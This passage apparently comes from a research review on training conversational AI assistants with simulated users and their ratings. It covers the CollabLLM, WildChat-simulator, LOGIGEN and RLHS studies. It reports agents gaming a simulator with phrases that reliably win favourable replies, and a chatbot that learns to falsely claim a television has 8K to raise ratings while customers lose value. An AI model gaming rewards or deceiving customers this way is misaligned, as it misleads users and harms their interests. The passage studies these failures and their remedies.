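Using the trained simulator's own ratings instead of the judge's cut the computation for the assistant's training run by 55% with no loss in the final score. That figure excludes the work of labelling the conversations with Gemini and training the simulator, though a company could reuse the simulator for many assistants.

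The table gives little evidence that the simulator's ratings are better than a judge's. The 0.3-point gain was smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant. The instructed simulator's ratings worked almost as well as the trained one's, although they agreed much less with real users. Nearly all the benefit came from training on some reasonable score, and the saving came from dropping the judge.

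Gemini wrote the labels and task descriptions and also graded the final answers. If it grades a certain style too highly, the simulator could have learned that bias and rewarded the assistant for the style, which would have raised the assistant's grade. This probably explains little of the improvement, because assistants trained with the instructed simulator, which had not learned from Gemini's labels, did nearly as well. But the experiment didn't test the assistants with real users, so it doesn't show that simulated ratings lead to real satisfaction.

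### Private reactions and credit assignment

Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, the method Zhao and colleagues use to score a customer's reactions, also relies on a simulated user's label, which is hidden from the agent. The label adjusts the credit for everything the agent did since the customer last spoke, including its tool calls.

The labels are most useful when every attempt at a task passes the rule-based outcome check or every attempt fails it. GRPO then gives all the attempts a score of zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. This happened in 39% of the groups of attempts for the smaller agent and 31% for the larger one. The customer's reactions can still differ between attempts in these groups.

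The scores by subject show how much of the overall gain came from telecom:

| Agent and test | Outcome reward only | With customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller agent, two telecom tests | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Smaller agent, seven other tests | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Larger agent, two telecom tests | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Larger agent, seven other tests | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Outside telecom, the larger agent gained almost nothing, and it got worse on two of the three shop tests. The agents had trained only on airline and shop tasks, so practice on telecom tasks can't explain the telecom result. Zhao and colleagues point out that telecom customers have to change settings on their own phones and report what happened. Their next message shows whether the agent's instruction worked, whereas an airline customer can't see whether the agent changed the booking correctly. When the researchers attached each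 reaction to a turn one away from the correct one, the gain disappeared.

These results measure whether tasks were completed, not how customers felt about them. The researchers did not study real users or infer reactions from what users write, and they leave both to future work.

### When people meet a simulator-trained assistant

Other researchers have trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) aimed to train an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined the quality of the final result with a judge's score for engagement, minus a penalty for length. A question that delays the answer can therefore receive a higher reward than a hasty draft if it leads to a better document later.

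The researchers then asked 201 Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. They report that the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the same model before training. The first figure matches the difference in the share of users who rated their document 9 or higher, which was 56.9% with the trained assistant and 39.3% with the untrained model. Those percentages fit groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points and the gain is of borderline statistical significance. The difference was larger in the share who found the assistant highly engaging, at 63.8% against 42.6%.

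An assistant that was only instructed to ask questions was slower than either, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". The trained assistant had a milder version of this problem, as one participant had to repeat information.

Wu and colleagues compared their assistant with untrained ones, so their study can't show how much the simulated user contributed. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and the other was trained on real users' messages in WildChat. In both cases, two judges supplied the reward, and the simulator did not rate the assistant.

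In the test, 283 people did similar writing tasks. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one:

| Comparison | Share of choices won | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the instructed simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against trained with the instructed one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

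During development, the judges gave the first assistant 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with its own simulator, compared with 68.5 for the untrained model, but people saw no difference between the two. A better score from a simulated conversation is therefore weak evidence of a better assistant, even when the simulated user doesn't do the scoring.

*CollabLLM* also used an instructed simulator and found a benefit, but with a different assistant and a different reward. Wu and colleagues scored each reply by looking ahead from it and comparing the result with a reference. Together with Suh and colleagues' result, this shows that an instructed simulator can be good enough in one set-up and fail completely in another.

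Testing the assistant with a second simulator can give an early warning that its high score depends on the simulator it was trained with. With the WildChat simulator, the first assistant's score fell to 72.9, while the one trained on that simulator kept a high score with every simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar problem called user-simulator hacking, in which an agent can learn phrases that reliably get a favourable answer from one model. Agents trained with a simulator that gave nearly the same reply every time did worse when another model played the user. More varied replies reduced the problem.

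An assistant trained with a simulated user can also work nearly as well with a real person whose answers are much shorter. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot-control agent trained this way completed 29 of 50 tasks with the simulator and 27 with a real person, although the simulator's answers averaged 30 words and the person's 4. The agent mainly needed to know which object to find, which takes few words, but it sometimes failed when the person's answer was too short to identify the right one. Task completion doesn't measure whether the person liked working with the agent.

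### Ratings saved and errors passed on

Simulated ratings save users a lot of effort. One pass through the 100,000 tasks in Naous and colleagues' experiment takes 2.4 million ratings, because each task is attempted in eight conversations of three replies each. Alexa asked for feedback after one request in 10,000, so Amazon would need 24 billion requests to ask for that many ratings. Paying people is not much more practical. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for a conversation that averaged 28 minutes. If shorter conversations cost a third as much, 800,000 of them would cost about $2.7 million.

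A simulated user can keep giving feedback indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. In *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search*, Owoicho, Sekulić and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user tell a search system what was wrong with its results. After three rounds of feedback, the ranking of results had improved by 35%. The researchers set the number of turns after which the simulated user would give up, but did not study how much effort the feedback would take from real people. A reward that ignores this effort may produce an assistant that requires too much of it.

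The simulator still depends on people because it learns from their conversations. WildChat's first million conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and users may expect more from newer assistants, as they did in the 2023 Alexa Prize. To check this, Suh and colleagues used a second simulator that had learned from later conversations with other models. The assistant trained on the older data still scored best. This is encouraging, but both simulators learned from people who had agreed to share their logs.

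The most serious errors occur when simulated users accurately copy real users' ratings, because real users can't rate what they can't see. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, simulated users thanked a chatbot for bookings that had failed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this limitation affects people's interests. Their chatbot advised simulated customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers had to ask about them.

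The researchers recorded the customer's satisfaction and the real value of the purchase. Buying nothing has a value of 0, and buying a product that lacks what the customer needs has a value of −1. For a suitable product, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives a value of 0.8.

Suppose a customer wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions on offer has it. If the chatbot says so, the customer is disappointed, buys nothing and gets a value of 0. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K gets the chatbot a better rating but leaves the customer with a value of −1. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to make such false claims. Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the average value to customers fell below zero.

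They then had the simulated customer rate the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product had the feature. Satisfaction and value now rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K. In a study with people, those who used the chatbot trained this way also made better purchases and were more satisfied than those who used the one trained on immediate ratings.

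A simulator can produce the outcome of a purchase in seconds, while a real customer might need weeks to discover a mistake. But the simulated outcome has to be realistic. A list of product features is enough to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no such list for predicting whether a cover letter will get someone an interview.
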